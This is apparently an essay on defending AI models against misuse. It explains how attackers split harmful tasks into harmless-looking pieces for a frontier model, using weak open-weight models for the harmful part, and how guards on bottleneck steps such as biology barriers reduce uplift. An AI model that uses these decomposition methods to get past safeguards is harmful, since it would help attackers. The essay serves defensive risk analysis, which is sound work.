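# Protecting the hardest steps of dangerous tasks from AI misuse

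## Why protect the hard steps instead of refusing the whole task

AI misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm deliberately, for example by breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. Developers of general-purpose AI models try to prevent it mostly by training the models to refuse requests that have a harmful goal. Preventing misuse has become more urgent as the models have improved. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon.

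Large harmful projects have many steps, and a person can complete most of them with a search engine, a textbook or an older AI model. A bottleneck step is one that a given person, at a given date, cannot complete with public sources, weaker models and their own skill. One strategy for preventing misuse is to safeguard only these bottleneck steps. This strategy is appealing largely because refusal has a weakness that better training may not fix.

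### How refusal works, and what it misses

A language model learns from a vast quantity of text, and some of what it learns is dangerous. Developers then train it further, most commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones. If people rate refusals above instructions for an attack, the model learns to refuse. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write trick requests and train the model to decline them. They often add classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block those in a defined category. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers use several layers so that one can stop what another lets through.

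According to the developers' own figures, attackers who had ten attempts at tricking a model got past these measures about half the time. Such failures are at least recognizable, because the model produced something its developer had trained it to withhold.

Decomposition is harder to deal with. It means splitting a task into subtasks that are done separately, possibly by different models or people. For example, someone may want to hide a security flaw in software that other people will install. Asking outright for flawed software reveals the goal, and a well-trained model declines. But most of the work is writing functional software, which programmers routinely ask models to do. A model that receives only this part of the project has no grounds to refuse, so it answers as its developer intended, without any safeguard malfunctioning.

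Fairly recent models still respond this way. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, a 2026 study, compared openly malicious requests with benign-sounding subtasks. On average, the benign-sounding version raised the score for actionability by 0.86 points and the score for access to information by 1.20 points, and both scores rose for every model. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, went from 1.25 to 2.03 on actionability. The study also tried general-purpose tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. These made no credible difference, although more sophisticated ones might have.

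That leaves the attacker with the part of the project that looks obviously harmful. For this part, they can use weak models, which are less capable and have safeguards that are minimal or removable. Many are open-weight, which means anyone can download the model's parameters, run it on their own machine and modify it. The original developer can't control what happens after that, and nobody else needs to know about it.

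### An experiment with two models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) measured what an attacker gains by dividing a task between two models. Others had already argued that a single model with perfect refusals could still contribute to harm, since some malicious tasks consist entirely of harmless pieces. Jones and colleagues added a second model. Their attacker had a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, which could do difficult work but refused harmful requests, and a weak model that would often accept harmful requests but couldn't do difficult work.

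The main test used 100 programming problems at about the level of an advanced university class. Each had three possible security flaws, making 300 tasks. To succeed, the attacker needed a program that worked and contained the flaw. The frontier model wrote a sound program from a request that didn't mention the flaw, and the weak model then edited the program to add it.

The experiment had two controls. In the first, each model tried the whole task alone in a single request. In the second, each model worked alone but did the two halves separately. The second matters more because it separates the effect of splitting the task from the effect of adding another model.

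Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, succeeded on none of the tasks, whether they were given in a single request or split up. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded on 2% in a single request and 3.3% when they were split. Used together, the two models succeeded 43% of the time. Claude 3 Opus had failed alone because it refused every time. Llama 2 70B refused nearly half of the single requests but only 3% of the split ones, and it still hardly ever succeeded, so it lacked the ability.

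This was the largest jump in the experiment, and results for the other weak models were more mixed. The table compares the better of each model's two solo results to its result with Claude 3 Opus.

| Weak model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

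Llama 2 13B gained little, probably because it refused more than four fifths of the requests even when it only had to do the editing. Mixtral 8x7B refused almost nothing but gained only six points.

Jones and colleagues conclude that the danger will grow as both weak and strong models improve. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for their main result. Llama 2 70B did nearly as well with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude 3 family (39%), as with Opus (43%), each with a standard deviation of about three points. Among the weak models, the improvement from Llama 2 13B to Llama 2 70B comes from fewer refusals as well as greater skill.

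The same pattern appeared in other tasks. On 130 problems that asked for hacking scripts, Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 11% of the time alone and 22% with help from Claude 3 Opus, which alone succeeded less than 2% of the time. In a test with explicit images of people in unrealistic settings, neither the frontier image model nor the weak one succeeded more than 2% of the time, but together they succeeded 30% of the time. A test with manipulative tweets is weaker evidence because its audience was simulated. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, a 2025 study, also found that decomposition helped an attacker, more with biology questions than with cyber questions.

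Jones and colleagues name two main limitations of the 43% figure. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the problems. They explain that expert judges for 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and that some of the researchers struggled to assess the code without AI assistance. They also argue that the attacker did not try to fool the judge, and that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for judging errors to explain. These arguments support the direction of the result better than the exact number. The image test adds support because the researchers labelled those pictures by hand without knowing which models had made them.

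The experiment has two further limits. First, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers ran them in April and May of 2024. A weak model today may well be able to write the sound program by itself, in which case the frontier model would add little on these tasks. Second, the attacker was an automated procedure. A competent programmer could have done many of the tasks without AI, so the success rates do not measure how much the models would help such a person.

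### What "safe" means when models can be combined

In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jones and colleagues define a safe model as one that fails to accomplish the malicious task by itself. Developers traditionally test for this. Claude 3 Opus passes because it refuses, and Llama 2 70B nearly passes because it is not capable enough. Testing each model separately would not have revealed the 43% success rate they reach together.

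They suggest treating safety as a property of all the available models together. They also consider defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce malicious outputs. A spell-checker would fail that test because it would correct a threatening letter, while a frontier model could pass and still supply the missing part of an attack.

This is right, but it is hard for a developer to act on, because a developer controls only its own model and sees only part of the evidence. An attacker can run the weak model on their own computer, so the harmful requests never reach anyone who might object to them, and the frontier developer's records contain only the harmless ones.

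OpenAI's investigations suggest that attackers do work in roughly this way. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that OpenAI banned for activity such as phishing and malware development. OpenAI's models refused the openly malicious requests, but the account holders mostly asked for harmless-looking pieces, which they then probably put to malicious use elsewhere. OpenAI describes much of this as a "gray zone", since translating a text or modifying code can serve an honest or a criminal purpose. Some of the operators also appeared to use more than one company's models, an observation OpenAI repeats in its 2026 report of the same title.

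The company responds by looking for patterns in an account's behaviour over time and relying less on any single exchange. This recovers some of the context lost when a task is split into parts, but not what happened on another company's service or on a private machine.

In the 2025 report, however, OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had given these people abilities they could not have gotten from public sources. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion and concedes that it could not verify what the operators did off its platform. If the finding is correct, the attackers got plenty of help with steps that would not have stopped them anyway.

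### Marginal uplift

The quantity at issue is marginal uplift: how much a model raises an actor's chance of success above what the actor could already do without it. In symbols,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model).

The second term is easy to neglect. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate of an attacker who otherwise had only Llama 2 70B by 39 percentage points. But Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B were also free to download, and Mixtral alone succeeded 25% of the time. For an attacker who picked the best option both with and without Claude 3 Opus, access to it raised the success rate from 25% to 50%. That is still a lot of uplift, but much less than the 39-point gain suggests.

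A model can add harm without raising the chance that an attempt succeeds. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) define the added harm as the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. They calculate each expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attempt causes. A model might leave an attacker's skill unchanged but make attempts so much easier that there are ten times as many. Protecting a hard step does not prevent this increase if the attacker never found the step hard.

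Sources agree less on what "without the model" should mean. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a 2025 proposal for estimating such risks, starts from attackers who use little or no AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, also from 2025, subtracts the risk if the developer does not deploy its model from the risk with the safeguarded model in use. A developer's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, sets its threshold at "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools. The assessment marks the policy down for never defining "material".

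*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of proposals from 2025, accepts that comparing a model with others already available can be informative but warns against relying on that comparison alone. If developers did, each new model could be slightly more dangerous than the last, and the total risk could climb without any single release looking unreasonable.

That is a strong argument about whether to release a model, but a safeguard on one step needs a different comparison, because it stops nobody if an attacker can download the same help elsewhere. A developer may therefore need a fixed baseline to judge its releases and a current one to judge its safeguards.

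### The proposal, and a difficulty

Given these definitions, developers should leave unrestricted the steps that weak models and public sources already supply, and concentrate their safeguards on the rest. If every workable route to the harm includes one of the safeguarded steps, an attacker may complete all the others and still fail.

Parts of this idea are already in use. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind, divides attacks into stages and uses bottlenecks to decide what to test. It defines bottlenecks as stages that present significant hurdles for the attacker and so give the defender a better chance to disrupt the attack. OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, rates a model "High" for cyber risk if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".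 Using bottlenecks to decide what to guard would be a small further step.

A safeguard on a hard step only has to recognise that step, without working out the user's ultimate goal, which a user can hide by splitting the task into separate requests. Protecting only the hard steps also spares honest users many pointless refusals, because refusing to explain textbook material inconveniences students and barely delays attackers.

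Ordinary refusal still stops people who state their purpose openly and have no better source of help, and repeated refusals can draw attention to an account. A developer could reasonably keep refusal as an outer layer of defense while relying on something else to prevent the gravest harms.

The more serious problem is that the hard part of each task in the experiment, which the weak model could not do, was ordinary programming, while the harmful part was easy. A developer who followed the strategy strictly would have to restrict ordinary programming, withholding one of its model's most useful abilities from nearly everyone who wants it. Jones and colleagues add that even a model that could only explain information well might help an attacker by preparing complicated material for a weaker model to use.

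The proposal therefore works only if safeguards can tell the hard steps apart from honest work, or at least if restricting those steps would burden few honest people. The experiment did not measure how common steps that meet either condition are. Jones and colleagues assert that many malicious tasks combine a hard, harmless part with an easy, harmful one, but they built their main test around tasks that divide that way. Building a weapon or breaking into a defended network might divide differently.

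A designer first has to decide which step to guard. The step must meet several criteria, including that an attacker cannot easily get around it. The designer can then close the step by blocking it with a narrow classifier, keeping the knowledge out of the model, or reserving the capability for users whose identity and purpose have been checked. The final question is how long the step will stay closed. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, so it may stay closed only briefly.

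## When guarding one step is enough

Guarding one step can protect a whole task if the attacker must complete that step and has no other good way of doing it. Two formulas cover most of the arithmetic for working out how much it protects. Anterola and colleagues use both in their models of cyber and biological attacks.

### How the steps combine

If an attack fails whenever any of its steps fails, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

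P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the conditional probability that someone who has completed the earlier steps will complete this one, so the formula is exact even if the steps aren't independent.

An attacker can complete some steps in more than one way. To get into a company's network, for example, an intruder might trick an employee or exploit a flaw in the software. The step then fails only if every route fails:

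p(step) = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Here each r is the chance that one route works, and the formula assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. Two routes that each work 30% of the time give the attacker a 51% chance of completing the step. Leaving out a route therefore makes the attack look harder than it is. Anterola and colleagues warn that a simple product would understate the danger in their biological model for this reason.

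In a hypothetical attack with four required steps, a fairly competent attacker without AI completes the steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.7. Multiplying these gives the attack about a 2.5% chance of success. The third step is the bottleneck. Even if the attacker became perfect at the other three, the chance of success would only reach 5%. But if a frontier model raised only the third step's probability to 0.5, the chance of success would rise to about 25%.

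### What a guard takes away

Suppose the developer now puts a guard on the third step that stops 90% of this help. Nine times in ten the attacker gets nothing and is back at 0.05, and one time in ten they get the full benefit and are at 0.5. On average the chance at the third step is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

and the chance for the whole attack is 4.8%. The model had added almost 23 percentage points, and the guard has removed nine tenths of that without restricting anything else.

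This assumes the attacker gets one try. With five independent tries, the chance of getting past the guard at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the attack succeeds about 12% of the time. To keep this attacker's success rate at 4.8%, the guard would have to stop about 98% of individual tries.

Real tries may not be independent. A classifier that blocks a request will probably block a similar one, and a developer that closes an account after the first block may not allow a second try at all. In the developers' figures in the previous section, attackers with ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time. If those attempts were independent, each would have had about a 93% chance of being stopped, so the invented guard is not too different from a real one. Limiting the number of tries can help as much as making the guard more accurate.

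Having to repeat steps can also work against the attacker. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that real projects backtrack and repeat steps because experiments need troubleshooting. If an attacker needs help with the guarded step on three separate occasions and gets one try at each, a guard that blocks 90% of tries will fail all three times only once in a thousand.

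A substitute route helps the attacker more than the extra tries do. Suppose the attacker has one try at getting past the guard but also has another way to complete the third step that works 30% of the time. The chance of completing that step is 1 − 0.905 × 0.7, or about 37%, and the whole attack succeeds about 18% of the time.

| Situation | Chance at the third step | Chance of the whole attack |
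|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 5% | 2.5% |
| AI help, no guard | 50% | 25% |
| Guard stops 90%, one try | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Same guard, five independent tries | 23% | 12% |
| Same guard, one try, substitute route worth 0.3 | 37% | 18% |

How to interpret the 18% depends on how long the substitute route has existed. If it was always there, the attacker could already succeed 17% of the time without AI, and unguarded AI help would have raised this to 33%. The guard still prevents nine tenths of that increase, but the designer was wrong to think that the step was hard. If the route is new, perhaps because someone has released a weak model that can do the work, the attacker's chance of success has risen from 2.5% to 18%, and the guard could not have prevented most of that increase.

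### Three tests for a step

These calculations suggest that a designer should rely on guarding a single step only if that step is required, scarce, and impossible to split into pieces that are each easy to get.

A step is required if every workable route to the harm includes it. Few real steps fully meet this standard. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a set of policy recommendations, calls synthetic DNA "currently the highest-leverage chokepoint in the biological threat chain", on the grounds that almost every pathway to engineering a pandemic-capable pathogen relies on synthetic genetic material. How much the remaining pathways matter depends on how good they are, not only on how many there are. In the invented attack, even with a perfect guard, a single substitute route leaves the attacker at about 3.5% if it is worth 0.02 and at 17% if it is worth 0.3.

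Anterola and colleagues don't claim to know which case applies in biology. They treat two of their six steps as having substitute routes, but they call it a contested judgment whether there are enough of these routes to matter, and say their paper can't resolve it. They also think the answer probably depends on the kind of attacker.

Scarcity concerns what the attacker could still do if the guard worked perfectly. Suppose the attacker in the example could already complete the third step 40% of the time using public sources and weak models. They would then complete the whole task 20% of the time without the frontier model and 25% with it, so even a perfect guard would lower their success rate by only five percentage points.

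Researchers disagree somewhat about how to measure scarcity. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the Google DeepMind framework for cyberattacks counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources. The methodology's developers at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, rely more on the likelihood of success at each step, which they think may apply to more kinds of risk. The two measures can give different results. For example, months of tedious work that almost always succeeds would be a bottleneck by resources but not by likelihood. Guarding that step would make attacks slower and probably rarer, but an attacker who completed it would be no more likely to fail afterwards.

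The last test is needed because a step that is very hard to complete in one go can still be decomposed into manageable parts. Suppose the third step has three parts, and the attacker can complete each 80% of the time with help that the guard doesn't cover. The attacker then completes the whole step 51% of the time, slightly more often than with the help that the guard was supposed to withhold. The other help could come from a textbook, a weak model, or the guarded model itself if the parts look like ordinary work, as they did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

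Assembling the parts also counts as a part. If assembly takes practical skill that the attacker lacks, the step still passes the test, although the guard should probably go on the assembly. Designers therefore have to test whether people can complete the step by dividing it up, since testing only the complete request wouldn't show this.

### Hard for whom, and when

How hard a step is depends on who is attempting it and when, so no step is inherently so hard that guarding it would work against everyone.

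A guard on a single step matters most for people who can manage every step except that one. It matters less for people who are much more or much less capable. A government laboratory might complete the third step of the invented attack 90% of the time without AI and succeed at the whole attack about 45% of the time, so a guard on the model would make little difference to it. A novice might complete the four steps with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, and so succeed 0.03% of the time without AI. Unguarded help with the third step would raise this to only 0.3%, because the novice would still usually fail at the other steps.

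The choice of step therefore depends on whom the designer is worried about. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a complaint by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, that AI companies and their collaborators focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus, so threats from states and terrorist groups get too little attention. If they are right, designers may be guarding steps that stop an amateur but that a group with one trained specialist would complete without help. Such guards can still be useful, but a developer should say which attacker each one is meant to stop.

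A judgement that guarding one step is enough can go out of date, because the attacker's other options improve. IFP reports that synthesising one viral genome cost $300,000 in 2002, and that the materials would cost less than $1,000 at today's commercial rates. Money, once a serious obstacle at that step, is now hardly one at all. AI could similarly lower obstacles of skill, particularly once freely downloadable models can help with them. Anterola and colleagues accept that this could happen to the steps that currently hold back biological attacks, and call the reassurance those steps offer "a monitored, time-limited assumption".

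### One strong guard or several weaker ones

A designer who may have chosen the wrong step to guard, or planned for the wrong attacker, can instead put some protection on every step. Batalis recommends this for biology. She follows the path from an idea to a release, lists policies that could interrupt it at each step, and argues that safeguards on AI models should be one tool among many, partly because pathogens can cause harm without AI. Safeguards on a model would miss those cases, while measures against the later physical steps would work whether or not the attacker had used AI. Biosecurity already works roughly this way. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes existing frameworks that cover laboratory practices and the monitoring of certain materials and synthesis techniques.

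The argument for concentrating safeguards on one step is that effort is limited. Each additional safeguard takes staff to run and blocks some honest users, so a developer that guards every step will probably have to guard each one more loosely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* supports this approach when a single capability makes an entire route to harm possible, because mitigation can then focus on that capability.

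Some invented numbers make the choice clearer. Suppose one strong guard stops 90% of the model's help if it is on the right step and none if it is on the wrong one. For the same effort, weaker guards on all the steps would stop 60% of the help, whichever step turned out to be the hard one. If q is the designer's confidence in having found the right step, the strong guard stops more on average when

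0.9 × q > 0.6

that is, when the designer is more than two-thirds sure. In the example, spreading the effort leaves the attacker with a chance of about 12%. Concentrating it leaves them with 4.8% if the designer was right and 25% if not. At exactly two-thirds confidence the averages are equal, and a cautious designer would then prefer to spread the effort, since this rules out the worst result.

Two-thirds is a demanding standard. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and it is even harder to tell whether AI is lowering them. Anterola and colleagues place the current barriers at three of six steps, relying mostly on expert judgment because there are almost no sophisticated modern attacks to learn from.

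However, the two-thirds figure assumes the attacker has only one try. With five independent tries, the weaker guards let the attacker through at least once 92% of the time, compared with 41% for the strong guard. The designer should then concentrate protection on one step if they are more than about 13% sure it is the right one. So a developer whose users can easily keep trying has good reason to make one guard strong, even when it is far from certain where that guard should go. The case for spreading protection across steps is better where each try is expensive or likely to attract attention, which is more often true of the physical steps that Batalis discusses than of questions typed into a chatbot.

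Guards at several steps can also stop more than 60% of attempts between them. If an attacker needs the model's help at three hard steps, and each has a guard that stops 60% of single tries, the attacker gets past all three only 6% of the time if the guards fail independently, but 40% of the time if one trick defeats them all. Three classifiers that the same company trained on similar data could well share a weakness. A classifier, a DNA supplier's customer checks and a laboratory's access rules are less likely to. When different organisations run the guards, they also draw on separate budgets, which removes much of the conflict between concentrating effort and spreading it. A developer could put most of its effort into one step and leave the others to people better placed to guard them, as long as those people are actually doing so.

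### When several steps get easier at once

So far, the example has changed one step at a time. This can mislead when the same skill helps with several steps, as it often will. Anterola and colleagues note that a team that has completed one laboratory step is more likely to complete the next. In their biological model, they estimate the probabilities separately for each level of attacker, which should account for most of this connection, but they leave it out of their cyber model.

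The connection between steps affects how much a guard helps. The 5% at the third step could mean that every attacker has a one-in-twenty chance, or that one attacker in twenty has the necessary skill and always succeeds. Suppose the second is true, and skilled attackers complete the fourth step 70% of the time while everyone else manages 20%. The frontier model again gets half of all attackers through the third step, but most of them now reach the fourth without the skill, so the attack succeeds 9% of the time. Multiplying the original numbers would give 25%, which overstates both how much the model helps attackers and how much the guard reduces the risk.

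That holds only while the AI model can't help with the fourth step as well. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple model of biological attacks to ask whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few with a great deal of power. Their model also helps to show what happens when obstacles disappear. An attacker has to pass N independent steps. The chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for weak attackers, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for strong ones. Attackers' power follows a power law, with many weak attackers and very few strong ones.

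If an attack happens in this model, the attacker is probably powerful, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak attackers quickly become the more likely source. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are a thousand weak attackers for each strong one, and that a strong attacker completes each step 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. Over seven steps, the strong attacker can expect 0.48 successes and the thousand weak ones 0.22 in total. Over four steps, those figures rise to 0.66 and 8.1.

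Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, apply this result to AI. They argue that making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain, so a tool can add to the danger even if it doesn't get anyone through the whole attack. They contrast this with a view they attribute to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, that a biological tool would have to shift the chain by itself to matter. They estimate that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, could make four of seven steps easier, though they describe this judgment as subjective. But making steps easier shortens the chain only to the extent that weak attackers become nearly certain to complete them.

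The same model supports concentrating on one step. Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits attackers. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, says they also allowed that a single step far harder than the rest might overturn their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat. He argues that biology has such a step, but his argument is theoretical and uses no measurements of the steps' difficulty.

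The novice from earlier, who began with a 0.03% chance of success, shows how these two findings fit together. Suppose a frontier model brings them up to the competent attacker's level on the three unguarded steps, while the guard on the third step works as designed and stops 90% of the help there. Their chance rises to 4.8%, about 160 times what it was. The guard still helps a lot, since without it their chance would have been 25%. But the designer treated the other steps as easy, overlooking that they were easy only for someone more competent.

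Whether the developer should guard those steps too depends on where else the novice could get help with them. If textbooks and weak models would have brought the novice to the same level, their real starting point was 2.5%, and restricting the frontier model on those steps would achieve nothing. A second guard is worth adding when the frontier model gives this attacker substantially more help than they could find elsewhere.

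## Finding the hard steps in biology

The calculations in the previous section began with a probability for each step. Nobody has reliable figures of that kind for biological weapons, because attacks are rare and governments keep much of what they know secret. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) explains that evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks stays confidential to prevent misuse, and that the danger of these weapons often rules out testing.

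Assessors therefore rely on indirect evidence. They study past weapons programmes, ask experts to judge each stage, test what AI models know, and run uplift trials, which compare people working with an AI model to people working without one.

They look for three broad kinds of barriers. Information is knowledge that someone can write down. Tacit knowledge is practical skill gained by doing, which written instructions do not fully convey. Olvera's essay on AI and biological risk, *Tacit Knowledge*, includes muscle memory and sense memory in this category. Materials and facilities are what an attacker has to buy, make or gain access to.

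An AI model can supply information directly, but it can convey tacit knowledge only as far as words and pictures allow. It can't supply materials, though it may help someone work out what to obtain. Safeguards on a model are therefore most useful at steps where people fail because they lack information. Researchers disagree about how many such steps there are.

### Histories and expert judgement

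Past programmes are the best evidence of what stops people who are seriously trying to make biological weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet weapon that a Russian institute designed and a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant received detailed instructions and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and surroundings then took three of the project's five years, and the result still differed from the original.

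Information was clearly not the main barrier at that plant, but the Soviet Union was producing a weapon in quantity. A small group might aim for much less and never reach the stages that held up the Soviet programme, or it might fail far earlier because nobody in it has the relevant training. History also can't show how much time an AI model would have saved, since none of these programmes had one.

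Expert judgement can at least address every stage of an attack, including those that nobody could test safely. Assessors divide the attack into stages and ask specialists how likely a given attacker is to complete each one, with and without AI. However, the specialists draw on the same sparse record. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive numerical thresholds for both cyber and biological risk, and concluded that the biological evidence was too thin to support one. In biology, their model was mainly useful for identifying missing evidence.

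Experts can also be wrong about which stage is hard. Before a large laboratory trial, described below, researchers consulted experts and ran pilots, but they still underestimated the difficulty of two of the main tasks and overestimated that of a third.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefense at George Mason University, argues that biological weapons are hard to develop mainly because they require practical skill and organisation. In her view, written instructions are always incomplete, because their authors know things they can't put into words and do things they may not notice. Instructions also have to be adjusted for each laboratory, because the equipment, supplies and even water may differ.

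She adds that no one person holds all the necessary skill. Some of it is shared within teams and is lost when they break up, and some depends on how an organisation arranges its work. A weapon must also pass through several stages after the laboratory, each requiring different expertise. Covert programmes find this especially hard because they usually start with little expertise, and the secrecy they need makes it harder for their members to learn from each other.

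Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI does little to change this. A novice can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and even correct advice is only another set of instructions. An expert could use the advice better but would still have to check it in the laboratory.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue instead that safety assessments give false reassurance when they assume a lack of tacit knowledge will stop attackers. Their main historical case is a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011 without scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes how he learned from online sources, chose among alternatives and dealt with unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations required for research on animal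 viruses.

From cases like this they listed "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, which they believe a model can describe in words. They then talked with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that the models gave accurate guidance for a laboratory procedure that produces a live virus, and conclude that models can already guide motivated people towards a biological weapon.

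Neither side's evidence settles the matter. The bomb-maker is a single case, and Brent and McKelvey chose him because he succeeded, so his case doesn't show how many others tried and failed. He also worked with chemicals, whereas Ouagrham-Gormley stresses how easily handling or contamination can ruin a living agent. The conversations show that models can state the guidance, but not that a beginner could act on it. But Ouagrham-Gormley's own examples concern production on a scale that a small group may not need. Similarly, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, wrote in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and warned against treating inexperience as a security strategy.

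Some of the disagreement is about definitions. According to the Virginia commentary, Brent and McKelvey no longer count knowledge as tacit once someone puts it into words. By that definition, a good enough adviser can keep shrinking the barrier. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work together, but she thinks the rest passes between them only through long practice together. The two sides could agree that models explain a great deal and still disagree about how much tacit knowledge remains.

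Which step is hardest also depends on who is attempting the task. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian news report based on a Guardian report, quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who says that AI can amplify existing expertise without removing the need for it. Other experts quoted there consider organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff the more immediate risk. These organisations already have the practical skill, so a specific piece of information could be what they lack. According to the same report, Anthropic disclosed in September five cases of researchers trying to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. These cases are hard to interpret because legitimate laboratories also run similar experiments.

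Where to put a safeguard depends on who is right in this dispute. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, restricting a model's answers will do little against novices, because they would fail anyway. She would put the effort into export controls and inspections, which make it harder for a covert programme to gather expertise and fit its parts together. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the model's guidance is worth restricting. They favour tests built around their elements of success, although they conceded in a June 2025 version of their paper that it might already be too late for such tests to help.

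### Tests of what models know

The cheapest way to assess a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tests knowledge that could help someone develop a weapon, including how to solve laboratory problems. The Virology Capabilities Test is more practical. Its questions, some of which include an image, cover problems virologists meet at work, and the test-taker must pick out every correct statement from a list.

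Models now do much better on this test than the experts who set the human baseline. The experts averaged 0.22, according to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and how Anthropic tested it. Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared to 0.56 for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 5, two other models Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic also gives models two longer tasks that involve designing a complex process from beginning to end on a computer. It considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Opus 5 scored 0.80 on one task and 0.87 on the other.

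These results suggest that expert written advice is no longer scarce for anyone who can use a frontier model without restrictions, but they don't show that the advice would get someone past a barrier. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) places such knowledge tests mainly in the idea and design phases of an attack, well before anyone has to make anything work.

*The WMDP Benchmark* anticipates the objection that equipment and materials are the true bottleneck. It argues that automation and outsourcing may make both easier to obtain, and that some knowledge can itself help a person get materials. It also suggests that knowing about more dangerous threats raises the expected damage even if other barriers remain. These are good reasons to test a model's knowledge, particularly if people will still be using the model in several years, but weaker reasons to treat the score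 as a measure of today's danger.

A benchmark also leaves out the person asking the questions. RAND (2024) concluded that the language models it tested did not substantially increase the risk in planning a biological attack, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reached a similar conclusion about access to information. Both studies are now too old to provide much evidence about current models.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result with models from 2025. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI models. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and worked under only one condition. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with only the internet (95%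 confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the novices with models also beat the experts. This comparison calls for some caution because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so even on written questions, the novices didn't get all the useful information the models could provide. The models' ordinary safeguards didn't hinder participants much, since about 90% reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse.

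### A trial in a real laboratory

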